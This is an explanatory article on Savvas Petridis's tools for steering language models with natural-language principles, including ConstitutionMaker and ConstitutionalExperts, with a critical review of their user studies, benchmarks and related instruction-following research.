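# Savvas Petridis's tools for steering language models with written principles

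## Who Savvas Petridis is and what it means to steer a model with principles

Savvas Petridis is a researcher at Google in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers and designs better ways for them to do so. Much of his work since 2023 is about how people with no training in machine learning can get an AI system to behave the way they want. One of his approaches is to have them write rules in ordinary language, and to build software that helps them do it.

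Most of the systems he works with are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce new text in response to an input, called the prompt. The prompt contains what the user has just typed and usually also standing instructions that a developer wrote beforehand.

Suppose someone sets up a chatbot to recommend restaurants and dislikes its first reply. They know immediately that they dislike it, but finding a rule that would prevent the next bad reply is harder. The reply may have been too long, or long only because it listed six places where one would do, or the right length but too eager in tone. Each diagnosis leads to a different instruction. Petridis and his co-authors built ConstitutionMaker for this situation. In its abstract, on Google Research's page *Savvas Petridis*, they write that the usual methods of steering a chatbot do not help users convert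 their natural feedback into changes to the prompt or the model.

### Conversation, prompt and training

The simplest remedy is to correct the model in conversation, for example by writing "shorter, please". This works because the correction becomes part of the prompt for the next reply. The correction usually lapses when the conversation ends, unless the product carries notes between conversations, and it doesn't help other users of the same chatbot.

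A standing instruction in the prompt lasts longer. If the developer adds "Limit responses to 20 words", the line appears in every conversation, anyone with access can read it, and the developer can change it by editing one sentence. The instruction doesn't change the model itself, though, so the model may still fail to follow it, especially if the prompt is long or another instruction conflicts with it.

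Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer collects examples of the wanted behaviour and trains the model further on them, which adjusts the numerical parameters that determine its output. This can teach the model behaviour that nobody knows how to put into words. But it takes data and computing power, and the developer can't correct a wrong result by editing a written instruction.

In Petridis's work, a principle is a rule in ordinary language for how a model should behave, and a constitution is the set of principles given to a model. ConstitutionMaker puts these principles in the chatbot's prompt, so they work as standing instructions. A person still has to come up with the rules, and Petridis's tools are meant to make that easier.

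The word "constitution" came into AI through a training method. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model answer provocative requests, criticise each answer using a written principle, and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harmfulness in further training. The principles shaped the training data, so the finished model did not need them in its prompt. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a comparable text, the Model Spec. Companies write these documents for everyone who uses their models, whereas Petridis's tools are for a person who is building one chatbot and has opinions about how it should behave.

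### From Columbia to Google

Petridis studied at Columbia University as an undergraduate and stayed for his doctorate, which Lydia Chilton supervised. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Savvas Petridis*, lists a paper on sending video over WiFi (2016) and one on automated fact-checking (2018) before he began publishing mainly with Chilton. He was second author of her *VisiBlends* (2019), a workflow for making visual blends. He was also second author of *PopBlends* (Wang, Petridis and colleagues, 2021), which used language models to connect a user's topic with something from pop culture.

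Petridis's Google papers followed his doctorate, which he completed in 2023. They present ConstitutionMaker; ConstitutionalExperts, which learns principles from labelled examples; and the prototyping tools PromptInfuser and MobileMaker. An undated Google Research profile lists him as a research scientist in PAIR (People + AI Research). *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), which presents models that generate music continuously while a user steers them, lists him among several dozen people on its contributions and acknowledgements page. This credit on a team project does not establish that he moved to DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He has published no separate statement of his views on AI alignment; his arguments appear in his papers, nearly all of which have co-authors.

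### SymbolFinder

In his doctoral thesis, *Designing Exploratory Search Systems that Stimulate Memory and Reduce Cognitive Load*, Petridis (2023) studied exploratory search, in which people try to get to know a topic rather than answer a single question. He argued that it tires people because it relies so heavily on memory, and he used the psychological theory of spreading activation to work out how software could help. In this theory, memory is a network of associated ideas. Encountering one idea activates it, and the activation spreads to its neighbours, weakening as it goes. If that is right, showing people well-chosen related items should bring to mind things they know but would not have thought of unaided.

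SymbolFinder, which he first published in 2021, applies this to the problem novice designers have in finding concrete objects that can stand for an abstract idea. In a formative study, done before building the tool to learn what its users need, Petridis watched five novices search Google Images for symbols of *old*, *exciting* and *innovation*. A search for *old* brought up mostly old people. One participant got to the Parthenon and the pyramids only after he thought of the word *ancient*. Petridis's first design goal was therefore to "enable recognition over recall".

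In SymbolFinder, the user types an abstract word, such as *control*, and sees ten groups of associated words, each with five pictures. For each group, such as "rule, government, governance" or "handle, lever, knob", the user answers whether it might contain a symbol of control. After this quick pass, the user explores the chosen groups, where the words lead to more concrete ones. For example, *regulation* leads to *referee*, and clicking *referee* runs several image searches, from which the user picks pictures. Petridis separated the two phases because pilot users had spent most of their time on the first few groups and ignored the rest.

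None of this uses a language model. The associations come from Small World of Words, a dataset in which thousands of people wrote down the first three words that a cue brought to mind. An algorithm sorts them into groups of closely linked words, and human ratings of how concrete each word is determine which ones move up the list.

Ten students without design training then tried both SymbolFinder and Google Images. Each had ten minutes per word for six words, three with each tool. Two graduate design students removed duplicates and pictures that did not work as symbols, leaving an average of 14.8 distinct symbols per word with SymbolFinder and 9.92 with Google Images. Participants also rated SymbolFinder as less mentally demanding, at 5.13 against 6.8 on a ten-point scale. Its advantage varied a lot by word. It nearly doubled the count for *simple* but was less useful for *rugged*, because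 groups such as "hard, rock, stone" and "mountain, craggy, rocky" overlapped.

The comparison was slightly unfair to Google Images, because its users had to copy each picture into a slide deck, while SymbolFinder's users only had to click. Petridis says this probably explains a difference in users' ratings of physical effort. Copying must also have taken up some of the ten minutes, though probably not enough to find five more symbols.

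He also watched three students who draw covers for a university science publication use SymbolFinder for three articles. They made 32 rough designs and developed six of them. The tool was good for getting ideas but not much help after that. For an illustration of police reform, it gave them the idea of scaffolding, but they went back to Google Images for a picture of it they could use.

### AngleKindling

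In *AngleKindling* (2023), Petridis, Diakopoulos and colleagues used a language model for a similar problem in journalism. An angle is a framing of a document that could become a story. Journalists receive many press releases, whose writers have an incentive to leave out awkward angles. The team met weekly with four professional journalists for three months and settled on a tool that would suggest what those writers might be glossing over.

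A journalist opens a press release, such as one from the New York mayor's office on new zoning rules. A sidebar lists the release's main points, followed by suggested angles (possible controversies, questions to investigate and possible negative outcomes). Clicking an angle highlights up to five sentences in the release that are closest to it in meaning, so the journalist can check where the suggestion might have come from. The tool also attaches one *New York Times* article to each angle as background.

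OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the suggestions. When the prompt only asked for a list of controversies, the model mostly returned lines such as "The plan will fail." The team switched to a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few worked examples before the new case. The three examples paired passages from press releases with angles the journalists had thought of themselves. The suggestions became more specific and more tentative. The team wanted them to be tentative because the earlier ones had often read like statements of fact.

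To evaluate AngleKindling, the team recruited 12 other professional journalists with 5 to 29 years of experience. Each spent 15 minutes brainstorming on one press release with AngleKindling and 15 minutes on another with features of INJECT, an earlier tool that retrieves past news articles and adds general hints about how to use them. All 12 preferred AngleKindling. On seven-point scales, they rated it more helpful than INJECT (6.17 against 3.92) and less mentally demanding (1.83 against 3.42). They also rated themselves more likely to pursue its angles (6.33 against 4.5), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

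These ratings measure participants' experience. Nobody judged whether the story ideas were better or tracked which ones became stories. The study also used a partial reconstruction of INJECT, with four of the original's six kinds of material and no search function. Petridis and colleagues concede that search might have improved INJECT's scores, but they doubt it because participants said they liked getting concrete ideas rather than articles to read. The interviews support them on that preference.

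### Recognising a good option and producing one

Both tools assume that people can recognise a good option more easily than they can produce one. This idea also applies to chatbots. Someone who dislikes a reply may be unable to write the rule that would fix it, but may recognise the right complaint when they see it, so ConstitutionMaker lets users select feedback that a model has drafted for them.

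The interviews support the idea. One journalist had not considered that the zoning plan might increase traffic until AngleKindling suggested it, and she immediately wanted to talk to city-planning experts. The measured results support the idea less directly than they seem to, because each study compared one whole tool with another. Google Images also gives people things to recognise, including related searches, and so does INJECT. But INJECT's users also had to work out whether an angle from an old article fitted the new press release, so AngleKindling's better scores are evidence that specific suggestions beat general ones. Neither study tested people working without a tool, which would show how much recognition adds to a person's own recall.

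The TastePaths study comes closest of those in Petridis's thesis to isolating a single factor. It compared two versions of a tool for exploring a musical genre, one starting from artists the listener already played often and the other from the genre's most popular artists. Twelve of 16 participants preferred the personal version, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, Petridis found no significant difference in any of the questionnaire ratings or logged behaviour. His summary that the study demonstrates prior knowledge to be "very useful" overstates these results.

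Suggestions may also have drawbacks that neither main study measured. One of the journalists worried that spending time on AngleKindling's angles would keep him from seeing others he might have found himself. Another, shown a suggestion that the zoning plan could lead to gentrification, asked, "Why are you feeding me that angle?" She thought it was possible but had no idea how likely it was, and she didn't want to spend days finding out.

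The journalist who feared being blinded also wanted to steer AngleKindling's suggestions towards finance and the economy, his usual subjects, but he could not because the team had fixed the prompts in advance. Petridis and colleagues considered letting journalists write their own prompts, but noted that novices struggle to phrase them, choose varied examples and avoid asking for too much at once. As a first step, they proposed that journalists write down angles as they read and highlight the passage behind each one. The tool could then use those pairs as examples in its prompt.

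## Turning reactions to a chatbot into principles: ConstitutionMaker

Unlike AngleKindling, whose prompts users could not change, ConstitutionMaker is for people writing a prompt of their own. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) began with a formative study in which two designers and six software engineers at a large technology company wrote principles for chatbots of their choice. All eight had written prompts before. They had 25 minutes and an early version of the tool, which let them talk to the bot, add principles and restart the conversation but didn't help them write the principles.

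The team collected 79 principles from this study and some follow-up sessions, for bots ranging from a chemistry tutor to the game master of a role-playing game. Unconditional principles apply to every reply, such as "Act grumpy all the time". Conditional principles apply only in certain situations, such as "Generate an itinerary after all the information has been collected". To follow that principle, a model has to determine from the whole conversation whether it has all the information. Other conditions depend on the user's latest message, or on what the bot is about to do. Some conditional principles also take several turns to carry out. For example, one participant wanted the game master to put small obstacles in the player's way and not let them succeed at the first attempt.

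The team drew three design goals from the participants' difficulties. The bots were already good enough that participants often could not imagine a better reply, so the tool should show them alternatives. When participants disliked something, they had to put the dislike into words and then turn it into a rule. They found that rules worked better when they specified what should happen and when, as in "Introduce yourself at the start of the conversation", but they were unsure how to phrase them, so the tool should help them write rules from their reactions. They also wanted an easier way to test whether the bot followed a rule, so the tool should provide one.

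### From a reply to a rule

A user of the finished tool names a bot and briefly describes its purpose. At every turn, ConstitutionMaker builds a prompt from that description, the current principles and the conversation so far, and shows three candidate replies from the model. If the conversation gets too long for the model's input, the tool drops the oldest turns.

The user can respond to any candidate reply with kudos, a critique or a rewrite. For a critique, a few-shot prompt gets the model to draft three rationales, or short reasons why the reply is bad. The user picks one or types their own. A second few-shot prompt turns the rationale into a principle, drawing on the conversation. Kudos work the same way, with reasons why the reply is good. If the user rewrites the reply, the model first describes how the two versions differ and then writes a principle from that description. The team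 added the description step because it led to principles that captured the difference better.

Suppose someone is building MusicBot, which helps people discover music. The builder asks it about punk, and it immediately recommends some bands. The builder clicks critique and chooses the rationale "The bot did not ask questions about the user's preferences". This complaint is about one reply, and it doesn't specify when the bot should ask or what it should ask about. The second prompt has the model fill in both, using the conversation. The resulting principle tells the bot to ask the user "what genres or artists they currently listen to" before recommending any music. The complaint didn't mention genres or artists, so the model has made it more specific as well as turning it into an instruction.

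ConstitutionMaker adds the principle to the prompt and generates new replies. The user can edit the principle, or rewind the conversation to an earlier point and generate new replies there to see whether the bot now does what they wanted. This check is quick but weak. A model's replies vary between attempts, so a bot that asks about genres after a rewind might have done so without the principle.

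### The user study

To evaluate the tool, Petridis and colleagues recruited 14 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, engineers and data scientists. All had written at least a few prompts. Each participant spent 20 minutes each with ConstitutionMaker and a stripped-down baseline, writing principles for VacationBot with one and FoodBot with the other. The team balanced the order of the tools and which bot was paired with each tool. The baseline allowed rewinding, but it showed only one reply at a time and participants had to write every principle themselves.

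Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker. On seven-point scales, participants rated it higher for writing principles that guided the bot effectively (5.79 against 4.0), for ease of converting feedback into principles (5.86 against 3.93) and for efficiency (5.86 against 3.64). They also found it less mentally demanding (3.0 against 5.21). They did not rate it significantly higher for helping them think of diverse principles (p = .06), though a study of 14 people could easily have missed a real difference. They wrote more principles with it, an average of 6.78 per bot against 4.42.

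The ratings measure participants' opinions of the tools. Even the guidance score is based on how strongly they agreed that "I was able to write rules that can effectively guide the bot". When participants rewound the conversation, they thought the bot followed ConstitutionMaker's principles better, but the team did not count how often it followed them. They could have replayed the same user messages with and without each principle, and had someone who did not know which was which judge the replies.

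The comparison also can't separate the effects of the three candidates and the feedback features, because the baseline had neither. The interviews suggest that both helped. One participant asked VacationBot for hikes for a family with two young children, and only one of the three replies mentioned that its suggestions suited young children. She turned that into a principle about using what the user has already said. When she later used the baseline, she missed having alternatives to compare. Others valued the ready-made reasons. A third version, with three candidates but no feedback features, would have shown how much each contributed.

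The number of principles is even harder to interpret. The team encouraged participants to write at least 10 per bot, but told them to write only those that would help future users. The target was the same for both tools, so it can't explain the difference by itself. But a target favours the tool that makes it easiest to add another principle, and ConstitutionMaker can produce one in a few clicks.

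Much of the difference probably comes from praise. With the baseline, participants mostly wrote rules to correct bad behaviour. One explained, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule from me." With ConstitutionMaker, they usually looked for the best of the three candidates and gave it kudos. There is a good reason to do this, since a quality that appears in only one of three replies may well be missing next time. But if the bot already behaves that way reliably, the rule just makes the prompt longer.

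### Whose preferences does the constitution record?

Of the 95 principles written with ConstitutionMaker, 40 came from kudos, 28 from critiques and 13 from rewrites, and participants typed the other 14 directly. When participants liked a reply, they nearly always selected a rationale that the model had written (37 of 40 kudos). When they disliked one, they usually wrote their own, selecting the model's for only 8 of the 28 critiques. Altogether, 45 of the 95 principles started from a rationale the model had written.

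Picking from suggested rationales is harmless if people already have a reason in mind. One participant liked that FoodBot had explained why each vegetarian dish was easy to make, then looked through the rationales and picked one that matched. Another case is less clear, because the participant knew only that he disliked FoodBot's answer to a question about several pizzerias, "Pizzaiolo has the best thin crust pies". He chose the rationale that the answer gave no information about the other pizzerias, and the model turned this into a rule about covering all the relevant items in a list.

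He later said that the suggestions had given him "at least one of many potential reasons" for his dislike. If the model had instead suggested that the bot gave no evidence for its choice, he might have picked that reason, and his constitution would have contained a different rule. Although the dislike was his own, the rule depended partly on which reasons the model offered.

Petridis and colleagues did not have participants write down a reason before seeing the menu of suggested reasons, so it is unclear how often the suggestions influenced them. They concede that participants may not have had strong opinions about vacation and food bots, which would make the suggestions more influential. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method in which a language model takes people's own written reasons for preferring one answer to another and rephrases them as candidate principles. This avoids suggesting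 reasons to people, but it requires them to find the words themselves, which ConstitutionMaker's users found difficult.

### Vague, narrow and conflicting principles

Some principles were too vague to have any effect. One participant, working on FoodBot with the baseline, wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences". They wanted the bot to ask about preferences and allergies before producing a meal plan, but they left that out of the principle. Petridis and colleagues propose that a language model could ask the writer to clarify a vague principle, for example by specifying which follow-up questions the bot should ask, and then update the principle based on the answers.

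ConstitutionMaker occasionally produced the opposite problem. One participant liked that VacationBot had asked him several questions before suggesting destinations, and he selected a rationale that praised the bot for asking about his budget. The resulting principle was "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options", and from then on the bot asked only about the budget. The team suggests clarifying questions for this problem too. They blame the habit of giving feedback at every turn, and also propose having simulated users hold whole conversations with the bot for its designer to review afterwards.

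Principles could also conflict. A participant using the baseline asked VacationBot for dog-friendly hotels, got three and wrote "Provide >= 10 recommendations". Later he wanted the bot to choose for him, so he added, "If I ask for a recommendation, give *1* recommendation only". The bot then alternated between the two principles. The team proposes having a language model compare principles in pairs and suggest a fix for any conflict. They think a diagram of the situations a bot can face, and its response to each, might prevent conflicts better. Either would matter more if several people wrote one constitution, since one person's principle can produce replies another dislikes, as the pizzeria rule would have for this participant.

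PAIR's *Model Alignment*, an open-source library based on ConstitutionMaker, lets new feedback add a principle, update a related one or delete one that it contradicts. The VacationBot participant wanted many options while searching and one when it was time to choose. His first rule lacked a condition, so updating it could have satisfied both wishes, while deleting it would have been the wrong fix.

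Two participants doubted that written rules suit every aspect of a bot's behaviour. One would have preferred to set reply length with a slider. Another wanted to draw the conversation as a path with forks, because her principles applied to different parts of it and were hard to relate to each other in a list.

### Corrections that last

Petridis and colleagues presented ConstitutionMaker partly as a way to make corrections carry over to later conversations. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) had announced a partial solution, a setting where users could write preferences that would apply to all their future conversations. OpenAI added saved memories in 2024 and has since extended the system. One stated aim is for ChatGPT to act on a preference, such as being vegetarian, in later chats.

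Lasting instructions can go out of date or contradict one another. In June 2026 the technology site Thurrott quoted OpenAI as acknowledging both problems in its earlier saved memories. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. He forgot the rule, and for months the tool left out preprints and AI companies' white papers that he would have wanted to read. He saw fewer papers but no error message, and found the cause when he read the tool's memory file.

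A short, visible list of principles makes such rules easier to find. But Google based the "refine prompt" feature in Vertex AI Studio, its tool for developers, on a method that rewrites the prompt directly from feedback without keeping a list. According to PAIR, this method needs one model call per piece of feedback instead of two, while a list helps people understand a prompt's goals and share principles between prompts.

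### How many principles a model can follow

Petridis and colleagues warned that a model might "forget" older principles as more accumulated. They suggested using the principles to fine-tune the model, as in Constitutional AI. Researchers have since measured how many instructions models can follow from the prompt alone, and their results differ greatly.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best models included only 68%. Arize's May 2026 rerun, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, reports that newer models included all 500, and that GPT-5.5 included 99% when given 5,000.

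GPT-5.5 did far worse on a different test. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints at a time, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and checked the answers with a program. GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15, but with seven constraints it satisfied all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three constraints or fewer.

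Part of the discrepancy comes from the scoring. Arize measured the share of words included, whereas Vasileva counted an answer as a success only if it satisfied every constraint. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying all of them is roughly the product of the separate chances. If a model follows each of seven rules 90% of the time, it follows all seven about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The kind of rule also matters, because a model only has to include a required word once, but it has to keep track of something like a sentence count throughout the answer. Vasileva found that with each added constraint, constraints on structure lost about twice as large a share of their initial success rate as constraints on wording.

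Participants also wrote about seven principles per bot with ConstitutionMaker. Vasileva's results probably understate how well a bot would follow them, because her constraints all apply at once and a near miss counts as a failure. Many of ConstitutionMaker's principles are conditional, so only some of them matter in any one reply. AdvancedIF, a benchmark that Kutomanov (2026) reviews in *Instruction Capacity*, is closer to ordinary use. Experts wrote its 1,645 dialogues, which have up to 20 criteria each, and GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of them on average. However, a language model did the grading, and model graders can be lenient. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, the success rate with ten instructions was 65.7% when graded by a model and 21.3% when graded by a program.

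Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models lists of 10 to 160 rules. When a list had 80 or more rules, no answer from any model followed all of them, regardless of how he formatted the list or whether he put it in the standing instructions or the user's message.

Models also follow rules less well as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using rules taken from real chats. Between the first turn and the last, the share of replies that satisfied every current rule fell by an average of 26% with one rule, 38% with three rules given at the start, and 63% with three rules given one at a time. Some of that last drop is because models had only one rule to follow at first and three by the end. But once the third rule had arrived, they also did worse than when they had received all three at the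 start.

Adding rules one at a time resembles correcting a chatbot in conversation. ConstitutionMaker avoids some of the problem with this by collecting the rules in one list and including the whole list in the prompt at every turn. But it puts the list before the conversation, so in a long chat the rules end up far from the newest message. Repeating them at the end might help. Kutomanov reviews a benchmark of conversations about images in which doing this raised the share of requirements that models met by 22.3 percentage points.

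### How to word a principle

The preference for specific, conditional rules in ConstitutionMaker came from what eight people noticed while writing prompts. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested other features of wording on a much larger scale. They used 185 principles and 1,800 conversations, each with two possible replies. A small model, Llama-3-8B, chose the reply that better fitted each principle, and the researchers checked whether people had preferred the same reply.

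The choices matched 57.8% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Positively worded principles, such as one favouring the most reliable response, did better than negative ones, such as one favouring the least unreliable. Positive wording multiplied the odds of a match by 1.27. Near these success rates, that is a difference of about six percentage points, although the paper describes it as being 27% more likely to match. Principles about behaviour did only about one percentage point better than principles about character traits.

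Kyrychenko and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on principles from Anthropic's constitution and had Llama-3-8B compare their replies with those of the original model. The pattern seemed to reverse. The fine-tuned models did best on negatively worded principles, such as one against aggression, and poorly on positive and abstract ones about benefiting humanity. It is hard to tell whether the positive wording or the abstractness caused the poor results, and the lowest-scoring principle was a negative one about ethical sensitivity. Across all the principles, Llama-3-8B preferred the fine-tuned models' replies only about 46% of the time, so the training had not made them better at following their constitution in general.

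These results give someone building FoodBot little help in choosing between "ask about allergies" and "don't suggest a meal before you know the user's allergies". Kyrychenko and colleagues tested broad principles used for training and for choosing between finished replies, while ConstitutionMaker's principles are instructions for what a bot should do at a particular point in a conversation.

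## Learning principles from labelled examples: ConstitutionalExperts

ConstitutionMaker needs someone to talk to a chatbot and react to its replies. A forum moderator who wants a model to flag hateful comments may instead have a thousand old comments that colleagues have marked as hateful or harmless. The labels don't include the colleagues' reasons, and working those out by rereading a thousand comments is slow.

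In *Constitutional Experts*, Petridis, Wedin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe a method that writes principles from labelled examples. It produces a prompt that lists principles for each label, and a language model uses the prompt to classify new cases. The labels also let the team measure how often a model given the principles does what its users want, which the ConstitutionMaker study did not measure. They could run a prompt on cases not used to write it and compare the model's answers with the labels.

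### How the method writes a prompt

The method uses two language models. The optimiser explains mistakes and edits principles, while the scorer classifies the cases. In the main tests these were text-unicorn and the weaker text-bison, both from Google's PaLM 2 family. The steps are:

1. An embedding model turns each training case into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar meanings lie close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts them into two or three clusters, whichever number gives the more distinct ones.
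2. For each cluster, the method creates three starting prompts from a plain question such as "Does the example contain toxic speech?"
3. The scorer classifies training cases with each prompt, and the method samples up to three of its mistakes.
4. The optimiser explains why each of those answers is wrong.
5. For each mistake, the optimiser proposes two edits. An edit adds a principle, revises one or deletes one.
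6. The scorer tries the edited prompts on validation data, which are labelled cases kept apart from the training data. The best three prompts survive.
7. The method goes through steps 3 to 6 five times.

Each cluster ends up with its own prompt, called an expert, and together the prompts form a mixture of experts. For each new comment, the system uses the prompt from the cluster whose centre is nearest.

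With three prompts, three mistakes per prompt and two edits per mistake, each round produces up to 18 candidates. Testing them all on the full validation data would take a lot of computation, so ConstitutionalExperts uses a method from an earlier optimiser, ProTeGi. The method tests candidates on small samples and gives more samples to those that have scored well or have barely been tested.

Changing one principle at a time leaves the rest of the prompt intact, so the prompt's history is easy to follow. An edit does not have to fix the mistake that led to it, as long as the edited prompt does well on the validation data.

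### Five versions of a hate-speech prompt

The team scored prompts by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are true cases) and recall (the share of true cases that are flagged). Suppose a dataset has 60 hateful comments, and a classifier flags 50 comments, 40 of which are hateful. Its precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and its recall is 40/60, or about 0.67. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is about 0.73 here.

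For ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments labelled for hate speech, Petridis and colleagues print the prompt after each of the five rounds. Version 1 only restates the labels, "The comment is hateful" and "The comment is not hateful", and scores 0.79. Version 2 adds threats of violence against an entire group, and the score stays at 0.79. Version 3 adds hate speech directed at an individual and scores 0.81. Version 4 changes the principle for harmless comments to a garbled sentence, "The comment is not hateful does not contain hate speech", and the score stays at 0.81. Version 5 fixes that sentence and scores 0.85. It also narrows the first hateful principle to hatred of a group based on protected characteristics such as race, religion, sex and sexual orientation.

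The largest gain therefore came with two changes at once, and the scores don't show which of them mattered. The team normally held out a fifth of a dataset for testing, which would be about 200 of ETHOS's 997 comments. On a test that small, a few comments can move F1 by 0.02.

Without clusters, ProTeGi and ConstitutionalExperts both averaged 0.84 on ETHOS, though ProTeGi's best prompt was much simpler. It asks whether the example is hate speech and tells the model to consider the context, but doesn't define hate speech. The scorer evidently could already recognize hate speech well, and defining it did not improve accuracy. But the principles let a moderator find and correct what they disagree with. For example, a moderator who thinks insults about disability should count can see that the list of characteristics leaves out disability, and add it.

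### The 10.9% improvement

The team compared ConstitutionalExperts with two other prompt optimisers, ProTeGi and Promptbreeder. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced ProTeGi, which has a model criticise the prompt based on a batch of errors and then rewrite it to address the criticism. In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) evolve a population of prompts together with the instructions for mutating them.

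Each of the six datasets has two labels. Besides ETHOS, they cover messages that people wrote to get past toxicity classifiers (one set of single messages and one of conversations), prompts that may break OpenAI's content policies, political statements rated by fact-checkers (Liar), and Arabic tweets that may be sarcastic. The optimisers' scores below are averages of three runs, with ConstitutionalExperts using clusters and the better of its two rivals using none. The last column shows scores for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters.

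| Dataset | ConstitutionalExperts | Better rival | Relative gain | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic single messages | 0.71 | 0.64 (ProTeGi) | 10.9% | 0.95 |
| Toxic conversations | 0.67 | 0.49 (Promptbreeder) | 36.7% | 0.84 |
| OpenAI policies | 0.86 | 0.83 (ProTeGi) | 3.6% | 0.85 |
| ETHOS | 0.86 | 0.84 (ProTeGi) | 2.4% | 0.75 |
| Liar | 0.74 | 0.68 (Promptbreeder) | 8.8% | 0.73 |
| Sarcasm | 0.65 | 0.63 (ProTeGi) | 3.2% | 0.61 |

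Petridis and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.9%, the mean of the relative gains on six datasets, or about 0.06 F1 in absolute terms. More than half of the 10.9% comes from the conversation dataset, and the gains on the other five average 5.8%. Both rival methods did badly on the conversations, scoring lower than a prompt that showed the model eight labelled examples (0.52).

The comparison also uses clusters for ConstitutionalExperts but not for the two rival methods. The team reports fairer versions too, in which the gain is 8.7% if no method uses clusters and 7.3% if all of them do. Clusters helped ProTeGi on some datasets and hurt it on others, so a user would pick the better version. Against the best score that either rival reached on each dataset, with or without clusters, the average gain is 3.9%. That figure slightly favors the rivals, because their versions are chosen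 by test score, but it is probably closer to what someone choosing a method should expect. Most of the drop comes from the toxic conversations, where clusters raised ProTeGi from 0.45 to 0.60, and nearly all the rest comes from sarcasm, where ProTeGi with clusters scored 0.74 against 0.65.

The result is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the p-value would have been the same if every gain had been a tenth as large. The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which depends only on the signs of the six differences and their ranks by size. If two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so all six would favour ConstitutionalExperts with probability 1/2⁶, or 0.016. This is the smallest one-sided p-value that six datasets can give.

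Promptbreeder may also have been a poor fit for these tasks. It scored 0.12 on the toxic single messages, compared with 0.50 for asking the model directly without examples. One of its best prompts, the one for the OpenAI data, begins with advice about voice assistants.

### Did the clusters help?

With text-bison as the scorer, clustering raised the F1 of ConstitutionalExperts by an average of 2.0%. With the stronger text-unicorn in both roles, the benefit disappeared. Mean F1 fell from 0.787 without clusters to 0.780 with them, mostly because the score on toxic conversations dropped from 0.84 to 0.78. Petridis and colleagues conclude that both the principle editing and the clusters improve performance across datasets, but the clusters did so only with the weaker scorer.

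One likely reason is that the cases did not form very distinct clusters. The silhouette score measures how distinct clusters are. For each case, a is the average distance to the other cases in its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the cases in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the case is about as close to one cluster as to the other. The average was below 0.06 on every dataset except sarcasm. At 0.03, a typical case is only about 3% closer to its own cluster than to the next one.

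The learned prompts overlap accordingly. In a run on ETHOS with three clusters, all three prompts describe hatred based on group identity, in slightly different words. The two prompts for toxic conversations differ more, since only one mentions sexual innuendo, but both list insulting and dismissive remarks. Splitting the data also leaves each expert fewer cases to learn from. In *One Prompt Is Not Enough*, Wang et al. (2024) had more success with a similar idea. They give each region of the data its own instruction and worked examples, and report an average win rate of 81% against earlier methods. Examples may suit this kind of division better than general rules, because a rule about hate speech tends to apply in every cluster.

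The stronger scorer also narrowed the gap between the optimisers. ProTeGi scored higher on ETHOS (0.88 against 0.86) and on sarcasm (0.73 against 0.65). ConstitutionalExperts was still far ahead on toxic conversations, but on the other five datasets the two were nearly level, averaging 0.776 and 0.780. The main advantage of principles over free-form prompts is therefore that people can read and edit them, with little or no loss of accuracy.

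### Principles against fine-tuning

ConstitutionalExperts with clusters beat LoRA on four of the six datasets, and Petridis and colleagues suggest that performance "need not trade off with interpretability and controllability". But two of those wins were by 0.01, and LoRA won on the two toxicity datasets by 0.24 and 0.17. LoRA also had the higher average over all six datasets, at 0.79 against 0.75.

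Its losses can be partly explained. ETHOS, where it lost by the most, has only about 600 comments for training. The toxicity data may contain patterns that fine-tuning can learn from many examples but that no person or model has managed to put into a few sentences. Principles look like the better choice for someone with a small dataset or a policy that changes often, but a platform with a lot of stable labelled data would lose a good deal of accuracy by relying on them.

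### Rules that overlap

The best prompt for Liar scores well but is a poor set of principles. It counts a statement as false if it is "true but misleading in the context it was made", and as true if it is "true but misleading in a different context". Another principle counts anything true but misleading as false, without mentioning context, so a misleading statement can match both labels. The prompt also counts a statement as true if its facts can be proven, which doesn't help a model that has only the statement.

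It nevertheless scored 0.74, against 0.40 for asking the model directly. F1 overstates the quality of a classifier that often answers "true". If half the statements are true, answering "true" every time scores 0.67, and the team did not compare its methods with a constant answer. With text-unicorn as the scorer, eight labelled examples in the prompt also reached 0.74 without any principles.

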